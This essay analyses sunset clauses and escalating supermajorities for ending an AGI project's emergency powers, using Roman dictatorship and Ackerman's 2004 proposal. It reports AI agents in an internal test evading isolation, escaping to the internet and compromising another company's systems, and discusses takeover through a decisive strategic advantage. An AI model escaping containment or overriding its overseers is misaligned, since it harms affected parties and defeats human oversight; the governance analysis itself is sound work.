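# Sunset clauses and escalating supermajorities for an AGI project's emergency authority

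## What emergency authority in an AGI project would be, and two ways to end it

Emergency authority is power to set aside an organisation's or a state's ordinary rules for the length of a declared crisis. Governments claim it in wars, insurrections and epidemics, often with good reason at first. It tends to be hard to end because whoever holds the power also has a large say in whether the crisis is over.

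The same trouble could arise inside an artificial general intelligence (AGI) project, meaning a private, governmental or mixed organisation that is building AI able to do nearly all intellectual work at or above human level. In a race with a rival, or after an accident, its leaders might argue that the usual safety reviews take too long and that the usual overseers are in the way. Even if they were right, any exception to those reviews and that oversight would need a way to end.

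Constitutional lawyers have two devices for ending emergency authority that do not rely on the holder's goodwill. A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless someone acts to renew it. A supermajoritarian escalator, which the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004, also requires a larger share of the votes for each successive renewal. No known AGI project has adopted an escalator. Most claims about how either device would work in an AGI project are therefore inferences from political cases, and a company board or a secret government programme differs from a parliament in ways that could matter a lot.

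### The project and the people who check it

An AGI project could be run by a private company, one government or a consortium of several. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research group Forethought, compares all three. Private companies have led the work so far, but in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China urged a government programme to race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

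The ordinary check in a company is the board of directors, which can usually dismiss the chief executive. Outside evaluators test some models at the company's invitation. Staff can object, resign or go public, and in July 2026 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement calling for an international capacity to pace the automation of AI research. The government's check is limited. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of the power to halt machines, finds that no US federal law settles who may order an AI system halted. An executive order of June 2026 declined to authorise compulsory licensing of new models, and when OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request, the request was based on voluntary agreements.

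A government project would begin with more formal oversight, at least on paper. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that an American project have a civilian board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or refuse large training runs, an internal audit team (possibly under a special inspector general), and an anonymous channel for staff to dispute safety decisions. In either kind of project, the body to watch is the legislature, board or council whose vote is needed to extend an emergency power (the renewing body).

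### What a project might claim, and on what occasion

A project might claim emergency powers to bypass its usual checks. It could skip the evaluations that test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a bioweapon or break into computer networks, before the model is used more widely. It could suspend the board's right to approve new training runs or to refuse a model access to more of the project's own systems. It could also restrict information by showing test results to fewer people or dismissing the outside evaluators, which it could plausibly justify by the need for secrecy.

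Computing power is harder to claim, since much of it belongs to other people. In the United States the obvious route is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that Congress has repeatedly renewed. It gave the president power to make companies prioritize certain contracts and, on its face, to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In a memo, the legal research institute LawAI considers whether the allocation power could cover chips and cloud computing. The wording is broad enough, but no administration had used that power since the end of the Cold War, even in the COVID-19 pandemic, and LawAI considers its use to license AI developers unprecedented and unlikely. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a government project which cornered the necessary computing power this way would in effect ban frontier training everywhere else.

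Finally, a project might act against a rival. Forethought imagines a project with superintelligent systems using sabotage, persuasion or force to keep others from building their own, though it calls this scenario speculative. A cyberattack on a competitor's training run would require much less capability.

An emergency also needs a trigger, the event or finding that allows someone to declare it. One plausible trigger is spies copying the project's model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough hardware can run. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so the project's lead may shrink in a day, which would give its leaders an argument for moving faster.

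Another crisis is news that a rival has reached AGI or is about to. Such news can be wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse recalls that several Manhattan Project scientists later believed mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven much of their project's haste. She would separate the people who track rivals from the people who build models, because builders have a motive to exaggerate. Her list of crises also includes a threat of war and a coup from inside the project.

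A model could also get out of control, and this has already happened on a limited scale. In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 AI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. Seven hundred of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

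### Going faster and stopping

Theft or a rival's breakthrough would tempt a project to ask for accelerating power, which is emergency power to go faster or escape checks. A model out of control calls for stopping power, which is emergency power to pause or shut down. The two look alike in a rulebook because both let someone temporarily override normal procedure, but letting them expire has very different effects.

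On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases but asked for a transparent process set out in statute. It regained permission in stages and relaunched Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after training a filter against the technique that had worried officials.

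Suppose the order had come with a ten-day sunset clause instead. On the eleventh day, Anthropic could have put the models back online whether or not the filter existed. Every emergency power has a default on expiry, the situation that returns automatically when the power lapses. When an accelerating power expires, the checks return: evaluations resume and the board's approval is required again. If it expires too early, the project loses some time, and its leaders can ask for the power back. Expiry does not undo what they did with the power, so a model they trained without testing still exists, and someone now has to test it. When a stopping power expires, the dangerous work resumes.

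An early lapse of that sort may be hard to repair, because a stopping power revived even a few months later may be of little use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that shutting down a rogue system is fairly simple while it runs only in datacentres, and much harder once it has spread to personal computers. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development as hardware spreads and algorithms improve, perhaps without recognising the point of no return when they pass it.

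A known end date also changes what people do while they wait for it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how a treaty capping the computing power used in training might end. Finke rates a fixed time limit well for simplicity and precedent but badly for accuracy, meaning whether the limit ends when the danger has passed. Developers who expect no renewal can spend the last stretch preparing to scale up quickly, and everyone with an interest in the outcome knows when to lobby. Finke still recommends an end date five years out, but wants a new organisation to spend those years working out conditions for safe relaxation. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions, they may extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A paused team inside an AGI project would wait weeks rather than years, but it could queue up work for the restart date in much the same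 way.

Lawmakers drafting powers to stop AI systems have so far left out an end date. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a system after certain incidents, including interference with a lawful shutdown instruction and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people. The Secretary must report to Congress. The company may petition within 48 hours and may go to court, but if the Secretary does not answer the petition in five days, it counts as denied and the shutdown continues. The bill has no expiry date or renewal vote, and it does not set out what would entitle the company to restart. Perez found the same gap in a survey of forty AI governance instruments from several countries, seven of which had binding stopping requirements and none of which gave a complete account of when operation may resume.

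Some measures belong to both kinds. If a government gives the nation's spare chips to its own AGI project, it speeds up the project and halts everyone else. When the order lapses, the project loses an advantage and its rivals start training again. Whether that restores safety depends on whether the project or its rivals were more dangerous. A drafter would do better to split such an order in two and write a separate ending for each part.

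### Who has to gather the votes

A statute with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless the legislature passes it again, whereas an ordinary statute stays in force until someone repeals it. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, describes this as trading a presumption of continuance for a presumption of discontinuance. The holder of the power must justify it again to keep it, and so has a reason to use it narrowly and be open about the results. The renewing body can also bargain. For example, a board could agree to extend a waiver of evaluations only if the tests for bioweapons skills resume, and the project's leaders would have to accept that condition or lose the waiver. Forethought suggests a related approach to governing an international AGI project as a whole, in which members start with an interim arrangement that they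 must renegotiate after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat did.

Under a plain sunset clause, a friendly majority can keep renewing the authority forever. An escalating supermajority makes this harder by requiring a larger majority for each renewal. In the version Ackerman sketched in The American Prospect, a president could act alone for a week or two, a simple majority of both houses could extend the emergency for two months, and later two-month extensions would need 60, then 70, then 80 per cent, though he says he is not committed to the exact figures. As the threshold rises, fewer members are needed to block a renewal. This blocking minority is the size of the body, minus the votes required, plus one. The numbers for a nine-member board are as follows.

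| Rule | Who must gather votes | Votes required | Refusals that end the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expiry date | Those who want the power ended | 5 to repeal | Refusing achieves nothing |
| Sunset clause, simple majority | Those who want it kept | 5 to renew | 5 |
| Escalator at 60 per cent | Those who want it kept | 6 to renew | 4 |
| Escalator at 70 per cent | Those who want it kept | 7 to renew | 3 |
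| Escalator at 80 per cent | Those who want it kept | 8 to renew | 2 |

The top two rows both require five votes, but a plain sunset clause changes which side benefits from delay. Without an expiry date, five critics have to find each other, get a motion onto the agenda and all vote for it, and the chair can protect the power by never calling the vote. With an expiry date, the power lapses if the chair never calls the vote. This holds only if the threshold counts all the members, because if it counts only those present, an absent critic no longer counts as a refusal.

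Repealing a power is even harder, compared with letting it expire, when its holder has a veto. A US president can veto the repeal of his own powers, so Congress normally needs two-thirds of each house to take one back. If the power is due to expire, half of one house can end it by declining to renew it. American law on national emergencies puts the burden on the objectors. *The ARTICLE ONE Act* (Protect Democracy, 2023) counted 41 declared emergencies still in place, the oldest from 1979. A chief executive who controls the board's agenda, or who can outvote the other shareholders, might have similar protection against repeal.

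These rules favour caution only when the emergency power speeds up the work. If extending a halt to a training run required the same escalating supermajorities, then at the threshold in the table's last row, two of the nine board members could restart the run over the objections of the other seven. After a stop, the burden should fall on those who want to resume work. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests this too, proposing that resuming training after a pause might need a supermajority of the board.

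### A lead too large to check

Both devices depend on the project still needing somebody's vote. It would stop needing one if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could override everyone else, including its own overseers. In one route that Forethought describes, AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence follows quickly, and the project can then automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army or disarm other powers before anyone stops it. A chief executive in that position could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it, and the same lead would make a coup against an elected government easier. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government starts with much more force and can step in. How likely this scenario is depends on how fast and how concentrated the acceleration is, which nobody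 knows, and on how long the project keeps needing things that outsiders control, such as chips.

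## The Roman dictatorship: six months, one task, no renewal

One of the oldest known time limits on emergency authority comes from the Roman Republic. For about three centuries, when the Romans faced an invasion or uprising that their ordinary officials could not handle, they put one man in command for a short time and expected him to resign afterwards. They called him a dictator, a word that did not yet mean tyrant. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) calls the office the first great experiment with states of emergency. He describes it as stricter than an ordinary sunset clause, because the power ended after six months and could not be renewed. Recent historians doubt that the limit was so firm, and they disagree about why nearly all the dictators left office when they were supposed to.

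### From the senate's call to the resignation

Rome had no written constitution. Its officials followed ancestral custom, and historians infer the rules from what those officials did. In an ordinary year the citizens directly elected the lesser officials and two consuls, who commanded the armies and could veto each other. The senate, a council of former officials, advised but could not make law. In *The Roman Dictatorship*, the historian Bret Devereaux compares this system to an American cabinet whose members each win their own election and report to nobody. The arrangement kept any one man from ruling, but it was poorly suited to running a sudden war.

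In a crisis the senate advised the consuls to name a dictator. The advice did not bind them, but Devereaux knows of only one refusal, in 431 BC. It ended when the tribunes, officials who protected the common people, forced the consuls to give in. If both consuls were in Rome and could not agree on a name, they drew lots to decide who would choose. A consul could name anyone except himself, and he usually picked a former consul. In 249 BC, however, Publius Claudius Pulcher was furious that the senate wanted a dictator because of his failures as a commander, and he picked a former slave of his, Claudius Glicia. The nomination was valid and Glicia's name went on the official list, but he had to resign.

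Ackerman thinks the ban on self-appointment discouraged false alarms. A consul who named a dictator put someone else above himself, so he had reason to resist unless the danger was real. However, a consul who wanted the post could ask his colleague to name him. In *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter written in the 1510s, Niccolò Machiavelli gives a different reason for leaving the choice to the consuls. Obeying a dictator humiliated them, but less so if they had chosen him themselves.

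Every dictator received a stated task, most often "for the business to be done", which in practice meant a war. Other dictators held elections while both consuls were away fighting, put down unrest, or hammered a ritual nail into the temple of Jupiter. In 216 BC Marcus Fabius Buteo's task was to enroll new senators, because so many had died in the battle of Cannae. A dictator's authority seems to have been limited to his task. When Manius Valerius took office in 494 BC, Rome was at war and the plebs were in open protest. He won the war and urged the senate to compromise with the plebs. When the senate refused, he resigned early, saying that he could not settle an internal quarrel with a dictator's powers.

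Even within his task, the dictator lacked some powers. According to Ackerman, he depended on the senate for money, could not judge civil cases and could not start an offensive war. Devereaux adds that he could propose a law to an assembly of citizens but could not make one by himself. The consuls, tribunes and other officials kept their offices, but scholars disagree about whether they could stop him. Devereaux thinks that he needed their cooperation and had no power over the tribunes. The legal theorist Lukas van den Berge, in *Roman Dictatorship*, writes that no other official could veto his decisions. The political theorist Andreas Kalyvas, in *Dictatorship*, believes he could override even the tribunes and force officials to resign. On any of these accounts, the ordinary offices still existed when he left, so nobody had to rebuild them.

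The traditional Roman dictator served for six months or until he finished his task, whichever came first. Cincinnatus, the most famous of these dictators, left after 15 days in 458 BC. He, or perhaps a relative, held the office in 439 BC and left after 21 days. Terms that short were rare, but resigning early was normal. Devereaux attributes this to ambition, since a politician gained more from a quick success and a showy resignation than from a few extra months in a command that would soon end anyway.

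### How many overstayed

Ackerman, who follows a 1948 book by the political theorist Clinton Rossiter, counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years and says that none broke the six-month limit or named another dictator at the end of his term. His number is about right, since Devereaux counts roughly 85 terms between 501 and 202 BC, held by about 70 men. Mark Wilson, in *Timeline of the Roman Dictatorship*, counts at least 85, and van den Berge counts 88.

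The claim that nobody overstayed is weaker. Van den Berge blames the modern belief in a strict limit largely on Theodor Mommsen, a nineteenth-century German historian who set out Roman practice as a tidy system of public law. In Mommsen's version, a dictator had to leave when the consul who named him left office, and after six months in any case. The Dutch legal historian Marc de Wilde concluded from the ancient sources that six of 94 recorded dictators had stayed in office well past six months. No surviving source reports a controversy about these overstays.

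Wilson calls the six-month term a myth. According to *Dictator* (2022), a review of his book of the same name, he thinks the limit may have applied to the first dictators and then fallen out of use because they set the example of resigning as soon as the task was done. One of his arguments is that Sulla, who took the title in 82 BC, would not have risked invalidating his own acts by breaking a rule still in force. This is weak evidence, since Sulla held office under a special law with no time limit, and the six earlier cases are stronger.

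Among 66 cases, Wilson's *Dictator* finds only one man who tried to stay in office beyond his assigned task. Others took on a second job, such as holding elections, but at Rome's request. So Ackerman appears to be wrong about the date but nearly right about what the Romans seem to have cared about, that a dictator should not stay longer than he had to. Devereaux makes a weaker claim, that no dictator in this period seized the state or joined a major insurrection, which De Wilde and van den Berge also accept.

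The tally is limited evidence for two reasons. Livy, the main source for the early period, wrote as much as four and a half centuries after the events and wanted to give readers examples of good and bad character, so he would have been more likely to remember a dictator like Cincinnatus than one who was slow to leave office. The tally also ignores what dictators did while they held power. Kalyvas argues that the patricians, Rome's hereditary aristocracy, used the office against the plebs in fights over debt and land. In Livy's account of 439 BC, Cincinnatus's deputy killed Spurius Maelius, a rich plebeian who had been handing out grain and whom the senate suspected of wanting to be king. Cincinnatus approved of the killing, but the tally still counts him as a dictator who left on time.

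### Rules or customs

Ackerman and Rossiter attribute the dictatorship's good record mainly to its formal limits. Someone else chose the dictator, his term was short, and he had to leave the constitution as he found it. If they are right, a drafter could copy these rules and hope for similar behaviour.

Other scholars give the formal rules less credit for restraining dictators. De Wilde (2012), in *The Dictator's Trust*, argues that moral and religious norms mattered as much as the formal limits, above all *fides* (good faith or trustworthiness). Van den Berge goes a little further, arguing that the informal restraints probably mattered more than the formal ones, and names Ackerman among the lawyers he thinks got this wrong. Lazar (2009), in *The Rule of Law and the Roman Dictatorship*, treats laws and institutions as only some of the things that restrain power, and complains that scholars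 often cite the dictatorship without understanding it.

Their evidence includes dictators who broke the supposed rules without causing a scandal. De Wilde identifies six who overstayed, and Lazar lists seven who passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government. Lazar's finding weakens the formal explanation less than it seems to if, as Devereaux says, the assemblies had to vote for a dictator's laws, because a dictator who needed their approval to change the constitution was still under a formal limit.

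The rest of the evidence concerns how Romans thought about public office. They worshipped good faith as the goddess Fides, who had a temple on the Capitol, and Cicero called it the foundation of justice. A breach of good faith could lead to prosecution. Servius Sulpicius Galba, a commander in Iberia, was prosecuted around 150 BC for his treatment of Lusitanian tribes, though he escaped punishment. The Romans clearly prized good faith, but it is harder to show that it made any particular dictator resign, because the stories about it come from writers who wanted to teach it.

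Devereaux offers another explanation, that a dictator lacked the means to stay in office. His soldiers were a citizen militia, so he would have had to persuade Roman voters to abolish their own assemblies. Six months was also too short to make an army personally loyal to him, so the formal limit still played a part.

We can't settle the argument by looking at the dictators alone, because for three hundred years they had the rules, the customs and the citizen army together. But in the same period Rome gave great power to a group of men who had the same customs and the same sort of army, but no ordinary officials serving alongside them.

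### The ten who stayed on

In 451 BC the Romans chose ten men, the decemvirs, to write down their laws in what became the Twelve Tables. While the ten governed, Rome had no consuls or tribunes, and citizens could not appeal to the people against a punishment. In Livy's telling, the first ten ruled fairly and wrote most of the code, and the Romans elected a second ten to finish it. Appius Claudius, one of the first ten, presided over that election. His colleagues had given him the job because they assumed that a presiding officer would not stand as a candidate, but he stood and won. The second ten bullied their opponents, and when their year ran out in 449 BC they held no elections and stayed in office.

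The decemvirs fell within months. Appius used a rigged lawsuit to try to get hold of a young woman, Verginia, and her father killed her rather than let him have her. The soldiers then deserted their commanders and left the city with the plebs, staying away until the decemvirs resigned. Some of this is probably legend.

The decemvirs had a fixed term, but nobody was in place to take over when it ended. The old consuls were gone, and new ones could take office only after an election that the decemvirs themselves had to hold. The handover therefore depended on the people who would lose power. A dictatorship could end without an election because the dictator's successors were already in office.

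The decemvirs were an awkward case for Machiavelli in *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius*. He had just argued that republics suffer from power that citizens seize, and never from power that the people grant by free vote, yet the Romans had freely elected the decemvirs. He answers that a grant is safe only if it is limited in scope and time. He thinks unrestricted authority for a year or more is always dangerous, because the outcome then depends on the holder's character. Under a dictator, the consuls, the tribunes and the senate kept their authority and could keep him from abusing his power. The decemvirs could make laws as the whole people could, with nobody watching them, and in their second year they grew insolent.

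He also doubts that good morals are much protection. In the chapter on the dictators he listed the uncorrupted Roman people among the reasons why no dictator did harm, but in the chapter on the ten he says that absolute authority corrupts a people very quickly and that its holders soon gain friends and partisans. This counts against relying mainly on informal restraints. In chapter 40 he explains that the Romans gave up their ordinary offices because the plebs were glad to be rid of the consuls and the nobles were glad to be rid of the tribunes.

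Arum (2024), in *Machiavelli Against Sovereignty*, observes that modern writers on emergency powers tend to read Machiavelli's chapter on the dictator and skip the ones on the decemvirs. He thinks Machiavelli meant them as a pair, contrasting the dictator's "limited authority" with the "absolute authority" of the decemvirs, whom neither laws nor other officials restrained. On Arum's reading, Machiavelli also modelled their election on the "royal law", by which the Roman people supposedly handed their sovereign power to an emperor. Arum takes the lesson to be that even free and fair elections can easily produce tyranny. A renewal vote therefore offers little protection if it can also abolish the offices that would check the holder of emergency authority.

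### Sulla and Caesar

Between 201 and 83 BC the Romans named no dictators. Their wars had moved to places such as Spain, Greece and Syria, and they sent out proconsuls, who held a consul's powers in a distant province with no colleague to veto them. According to Wilson's *Dictator*, the senators also preferred to act collectively and grew reluctant to trust one man with so much power.

Some of the new commands lasted for years. The general Gaius Marius held command without a break from 107 to 100 BC. In 88 BC, Lucius Cornelius Sulla was in his third straight year with troops. His enemies in Rome took away his command for the next year, and he marched his army on the city. He then led the same soldiers in the East from 87 to 83 BC, brought them back to Italy and won a civil war. Devereaux thinks these long commands, far more than any shift to a professional army, explain why soldiers would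 follow a general against the Republic. By 83 BC, Sulla's men also had reason to fear punishment if he lost.

When Sulla took Rome in 82 BC, one consul was soon dead and the other had fled. Custom called for an interrex, who held office for five days and could only hold elections for new consuls. Sulla told the senate to choose one, and had him propose a law naming Sulla dictator "for reforming the constitution of the Republic", a task no earlier dictator had received. The citizens voted while his army was killing thousands of his opponents. The law let him legislate alone, put him outside the tribunes' power and set no end date.

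Sulla rewrote much of the constitution, became consul for 80 BC and then resigned the dictatorship, by 79 BC at the latest. No rule required him to resign, which gives some support to those who stress informal restraints. Wilson's *Dictator* presents him as following the old dictators, who left when they thought their task was complete. But he alone decided when his task was complete, and others could copy the law that had made him dictator.

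Julius Caesar followed Sulla's example. He commanded a large army in Gaul from 58 to 50 BC, invaded Italy in 49 BC and became dictator that year under a law proposed by Marcus Aemilius Lepidus, one of the praetors, who ranked just below the consuls. Like Sulla, he could legislate alone, and he openly threatened the tribunes. The length of his later terms is uncertain. Devereaux presumes that he had the office renewed every six months, while van den Berge counts at least four appointments. On the usual reconstruction, these ran for eleven days in 49 BC, a year from 48 BC, ten years from 46 BC and for life from February 44 BC. If that is right, each grant was longer than the last, even though an escalating supermajority rule would have made each renewal harder to get. A group of senators killed him on 15 March 44 BC. Mark Antony, who had been his deputy, then carried a law that made it a capital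 crime to nominate a dictator or accept the post.

Sulla first marched on Rome as consul and Caesar as proconsul, and both became dictator only after taking the city, so neither got his power from the office. Machiavelli argued that long commands, not the title of dictator, made Rome servile, since men with force can easily find a title. By the time Sulla and Caesar took the office, nobody could enforce the old time limit against them, so their rule does not show that the limit itself was ineffective.

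### What the expiry date depended on

An expiry date in an AGI project's rules would need similar support from the institutions around it. It would help if whoever declared the emergency did not also receive the power. A company's chief executive might well do both, and so would have none of a consul's reasons to hesitate. Ackerman does not copy the Roman arrangement, because it would be odd to replace an experienced leader just when things got worst. But a project could keep its chief executive and let the board declare the emergency. The board would give up some of its own powers each time, which ought to make it careful.

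Who is still in place when the emergency authority expires matters just as much. If the chief executive has used the emergency to dissolve the board, dismiss the outside evaluators and break up the audit team, nobody is left to take the power back. A drafter with the decemvirs in mind would forbid the holder to remove anyone due to take back the power. The same clause could let those people meet without the holder calling them.

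Custom would probably restrain the leaders of an AGI project less than it restrained Roman dictators. Dictators came from a small class of men who had grown up admiring early resignations and had to live among their peers after leaving office. AGI companies are young, and their leaders have no comparable tradition of giving back extraordinary power.

The army is harder to match. Its nearest equivalent in an AGI project is control of the computers and model weights, together with the staff who run them. Engineers who would refuse an order once the power had expired resemble the soldiers who walked out on the decemvirs, while those whose fortunes or legal safety depend on the leader staying in charge are closer to Sulla's veterans. Short terms of emergency command would help with human staff, because personal loyalty takes time to build. They would help much less if AI agents did most of the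 work and, from the first day, obeyed whoever controlled their instructions.

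## Ackerman's 2004 proposal for escalating majorities

Ackerman wrote *The Emergency Constitution* two and a half years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he expected more attacks on that scale. He thought politicians would respond to each one with new repressive laws, so that even four or five attacks in fifty years could ruin civil liberties. He wanted to give governments strong powers immediately after an attack and then make those powers steadily harder to keep.

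Ackerman mainly had detention in mind. The police could hold suspected terrorists for 45 to 60 days on less evidence than the criminal law normally requires, in the hope of catching some of the people planning a second strike. The government would compensate innocent detainees. He did not trust judges to control this power alone, because they tend to defer to the government during a crisis and stand up to it only years later. He took from the Romans the idea that politicians should check one another.

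### The timetable

The timetable in Ackerman's essay is slightly fuller than the one he sketched in The American Prospect. The executive can act alone for one week, or for up to two if the legislature is not sitting. The first extension needs a simple majority and lasts two or three months. Later extensions need 60, 70 and then 80 per cent. The table shows the votes in a chamber of 100, assuming that the first extension lasts two months and that every threshold is a share of all members.

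| When | Votes needed to continue | Refusals that end it | How long the powers then last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | None | None possible yet | One week |
| End of the first week | 51 | 50 | Two months |
| Month 2 | 60 | 41 | Two months |
| Month 4 | 70 | 31 | Two months |
| Month 6, and every two months afterwards | 80 | 21 | Two months |

The threshold stops rising at 80 per cent, so an emergency can in principle go on for ever. In the United States, both houses of Congress would have to agree, so 21 senators could end an emergency even if every member of the House supported it.

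A government that lost a vote to extend an emergency might try to let it lapse and declare a new one the next day by simple majority. Ackerman blocks this in a footnote by starting the threshold for a new emergency where the old one stopped and lowering it on the same schedule. If a vote at 80 per cent fails in month six, a new emergency needs 80 per cent during the next two months, then 70, then 60, and a simple majority only after six months. The drawback is that declaring an emergency over an unrelated attack a few weeks after the lapse would also have to meet the highest threshold. Ackerman does expect legislatures to reach 80 per cent if terrorists strike repeatedly with devastating effect.

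The rising threshold can end an emergency months earlier than a simple majority rule would. Suppose 95 of the 100 members support the emergency at the first vote, and five of them withdraw their support every two months. Under a simple majority rule, the emergency would last until month 18, when support reached 50. Under the escalator, it would be renewed in month six with exactly the 80 votes required, then fail in month eight with 75. But if support fell to 85 and stayed there, neither rule would ever end the emergency.

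In *This Is Not a War*, a reply to his critics, Ackerman (2004) predicted that the escalator would end emergencies within six or eight months except in the most awful circumstances. He thinks almost any escalator would be better than none, even one that rises more slowly or requires smaller majorities.

### Why the majorities rise

Part of Ackerman's argument applies to short terms of any kind. Every two months, politicians and the press have to ask again whether the country still needs emergency powers, and the vote reminds everybody that the arrangement is temporary. Canada already had a similar rule, with a vote every thirty days for terrorist threats to public order. He worries, though, that a loyal majority would vote yes every time, until people stopped seeing emergency powers as extraordinary. When the threshold is rising to 80 per cent, everyone can see that the powers will probably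 end, because modern societies are too divided to keep up that much agreement for long.

He also argues that detention does more damage to a person's life the longer it lasts, so the government should need more support to continue it. This is a good reason to limit how long the police can hold any one person, but a weaker reason for escalating majorities, since his scheme already requires hard evidence against each detainee after 60 days at the latest.

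His point about elections seems better to me than it may first look, or at least it applies to more than terrorism.

A governing party can campaign on an emergency by telling voters that patriots must stand behind the government. Once it needs 70 or 80 per cent of the legislature to extend the emergency, it depends on opposition votes and can no longer easily present itself as the country's only saviour. As the threshold rises, smaller parties gain a veto. Some of them may represent the people the police are detaining, and Ackerman expected this to matter more in Europe, with its larger Muslim minorities, than in the United States.

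A president who will need 60 per cent of the legislature's votes in two months and 70 per cent in four has a reason to restrain the police now. Ackerman therefore expects the rising threshold to make emergencies milder as well as shorter. It should also affect prosecutors and judges. Prosecutors know they will have to handle all the detainees' cases when the emergency ends, so they have a reason to build those cases or let people go. Judges get a public signal that it is time to return to their usual standards.

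The escalator also helps legislators who dislike the emergency but are afraid to oppose it. Right after an attack, the government will get its simple majority whatever they do, so they lose little by voting yes. A few months later, they can vote no and point to their earlier votes as proof that they are not soft on terrorism. Because the threshold has risen by then, only a fairly small number of them have to change sides to end the emergency.

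Ackerman thinks the Congress of 2001 and 2002 had enough potential opponents to block an extension. He cites an American Civil Liberties Union scorecard on which 115 members of the House sided with the group on 80 per cent of fifteen civil liberties issues. At the 80 per cent stage, only 88 of the 435 members would have to refuse an extension. However, the same Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, by overwhelming margins just after the attacks. The scorecard shows that potential opponents existed, but not that they would have held out under pressure.

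### Why not a new leader or a final date

Ackerman discussed two other ways to stop an emergency from dragging on. He rejected Rome's temporary change of leader, which suited a city with yearly consuls better than it would suit a modern country led by career politicians. Under the escalator, the leader stays in office but must keep asking for votes.

Poland's constitution limits an emergency to 150 days, whatever the circumstances. The president can declare one for up to 90 days, and the Sejm, the stronger house of parliament, can extend it once, for up to 60 more. Ackerman traces this limit to the long emergency that Poles lived under in the 1980s, and he admires its focus on ending emergencies. But if the danger is still real on day 151, officials will be tempted to break the law, which he is determined to avoid. With an escalator, an overwhelming majority could still extend the emergency.

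In practice, the two systems might end most emergencies at about the same time, since Poland's five months is not much shorter than Ackerman's six or eight. In the rare long crisis, Poland's rule protects people by ending emergency powers even when nearly every legislator wants to extend them, while the escalator allows the extension. Which is better depends on whether such wide agreement is more likely to reflect a real danger or a shared panic.

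### Keeping the opposition informed

The escalator gives a government an extra reason to hide its mistakes, because it needs opposition votes and can't count on party loyalty to get it through a scandal. Ackerman therefore gives opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. They also supply the chair, but they have to offer three candidates and let the governing party choose the one it finds least objectionable. In a presidential system, "opposition" means the party that does not hold the presidency, even if it controls the legislature.

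The executive would have to give these committees complete and immediate access to all documents. The committees would decide how much to publish and would report to the other legislators before each vote, in secret session if necessary. Ackerman expects opposition members to be reasonably careful about what they disclose. They would have little reason to protect the government from embarrassment, but they would not want voters to accuse them of helping terrorists. In his reply, he also rules out government disinformation, which a leader could use to trick the opposition into voting for another extension.

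After the emergency, the legislature would hold an inquest, again with an opposition chair and majority, and publish a report within a year. An AGI project has no opposition party, so the nearest equivalent might be directors whom the chief executive can neither appoint nor remove, with their own access to test results and logs.

Other rules protect the votes. The holder of emergency power could not change the basic laws that organise the legislature, the courts and the executive. It also could not censor, partly because a censored opposition would have a new motive to end the emergency too soon. Ackerman might allow one six-month election delay if 80 per cent of the legislature agreed.

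A leader might also lose the vote and keep using emergency powers. Ackerman would have the courts begin hearing detainees' cases as soon as the emergency lapsed. Officials across the country would then have to choose between the leader and the constitution. The judges' case would be unusually easy to explain, because anyone can see that 75 votes fall short of the required 80.

A single vote would renew all the powers or none of them. David Cole, a civil liberties lawyer, had objected that different powers need different lengths of time. For instance, a government might build expensive checkpoints around the nation's reservoirs and have to abandon them after two months. Ackerman accepts that some money would be wasted, but he thinks that with a separate vote on each power, the public would lose track of who had supported what and agencies would quietly keep their favourite powers.

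This is a good argument for putting all of an AGI project's accelerating powers into one package. It does not justify adding stopping powers to that package, because the directors would then be unable to end a waiver of safety tests without also ending a pause.

### An attack that has already happened

Ackerman would allow an emergency only after a terrorist attack that had killed large numbers of people and threatened to lead to more attacks. A "clear and present danger" of an attack would not be enough. Security services send leaders reports of serious threats every day and have no incentive to play them down, so a leader could nearly always find one to justify an emergency. The report would be secret, and the situation would have changed by the time a court had examined it, but a major attack is a public fact. Some people suggested a fixed minimum to him, such as 1,000 deaths, but he preferred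 to leave the threshold to political judgement and rely on the legislature to rebuke a false alarm within a week.

Ackerman had in mind the abuse of emergency powers by India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi. In 1975 a court found her guilty of electoral offences, and the Supreme Court limited her role in parliament while she appealed. She then declared an emergency, although, as Ackerman points out, there had been no attack or similar catastrophe.

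The constitutional lawyers Tribe and Gudridge (2004) criticised the scheme at length in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, arguing, among other things, that such a high bar fits badly with the aim of reassuring the public. Ackerman answers that panic comes from the shock of not knowing what will happen next, and that as time passes without another attack, people can judge the risk more sensibly and ordinary law is enough.

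By the same test, an AGI project could declare an emergency after its model weights were stolen or a model escaped, but not because of a report that a rival was close to AGI. That seems right for the power to speed up, because the people who write such reports may want the project to move faster. It would be a bad rule for the power to pause, because a project should not have to wait until a model that looks dangerous has hurt someone.

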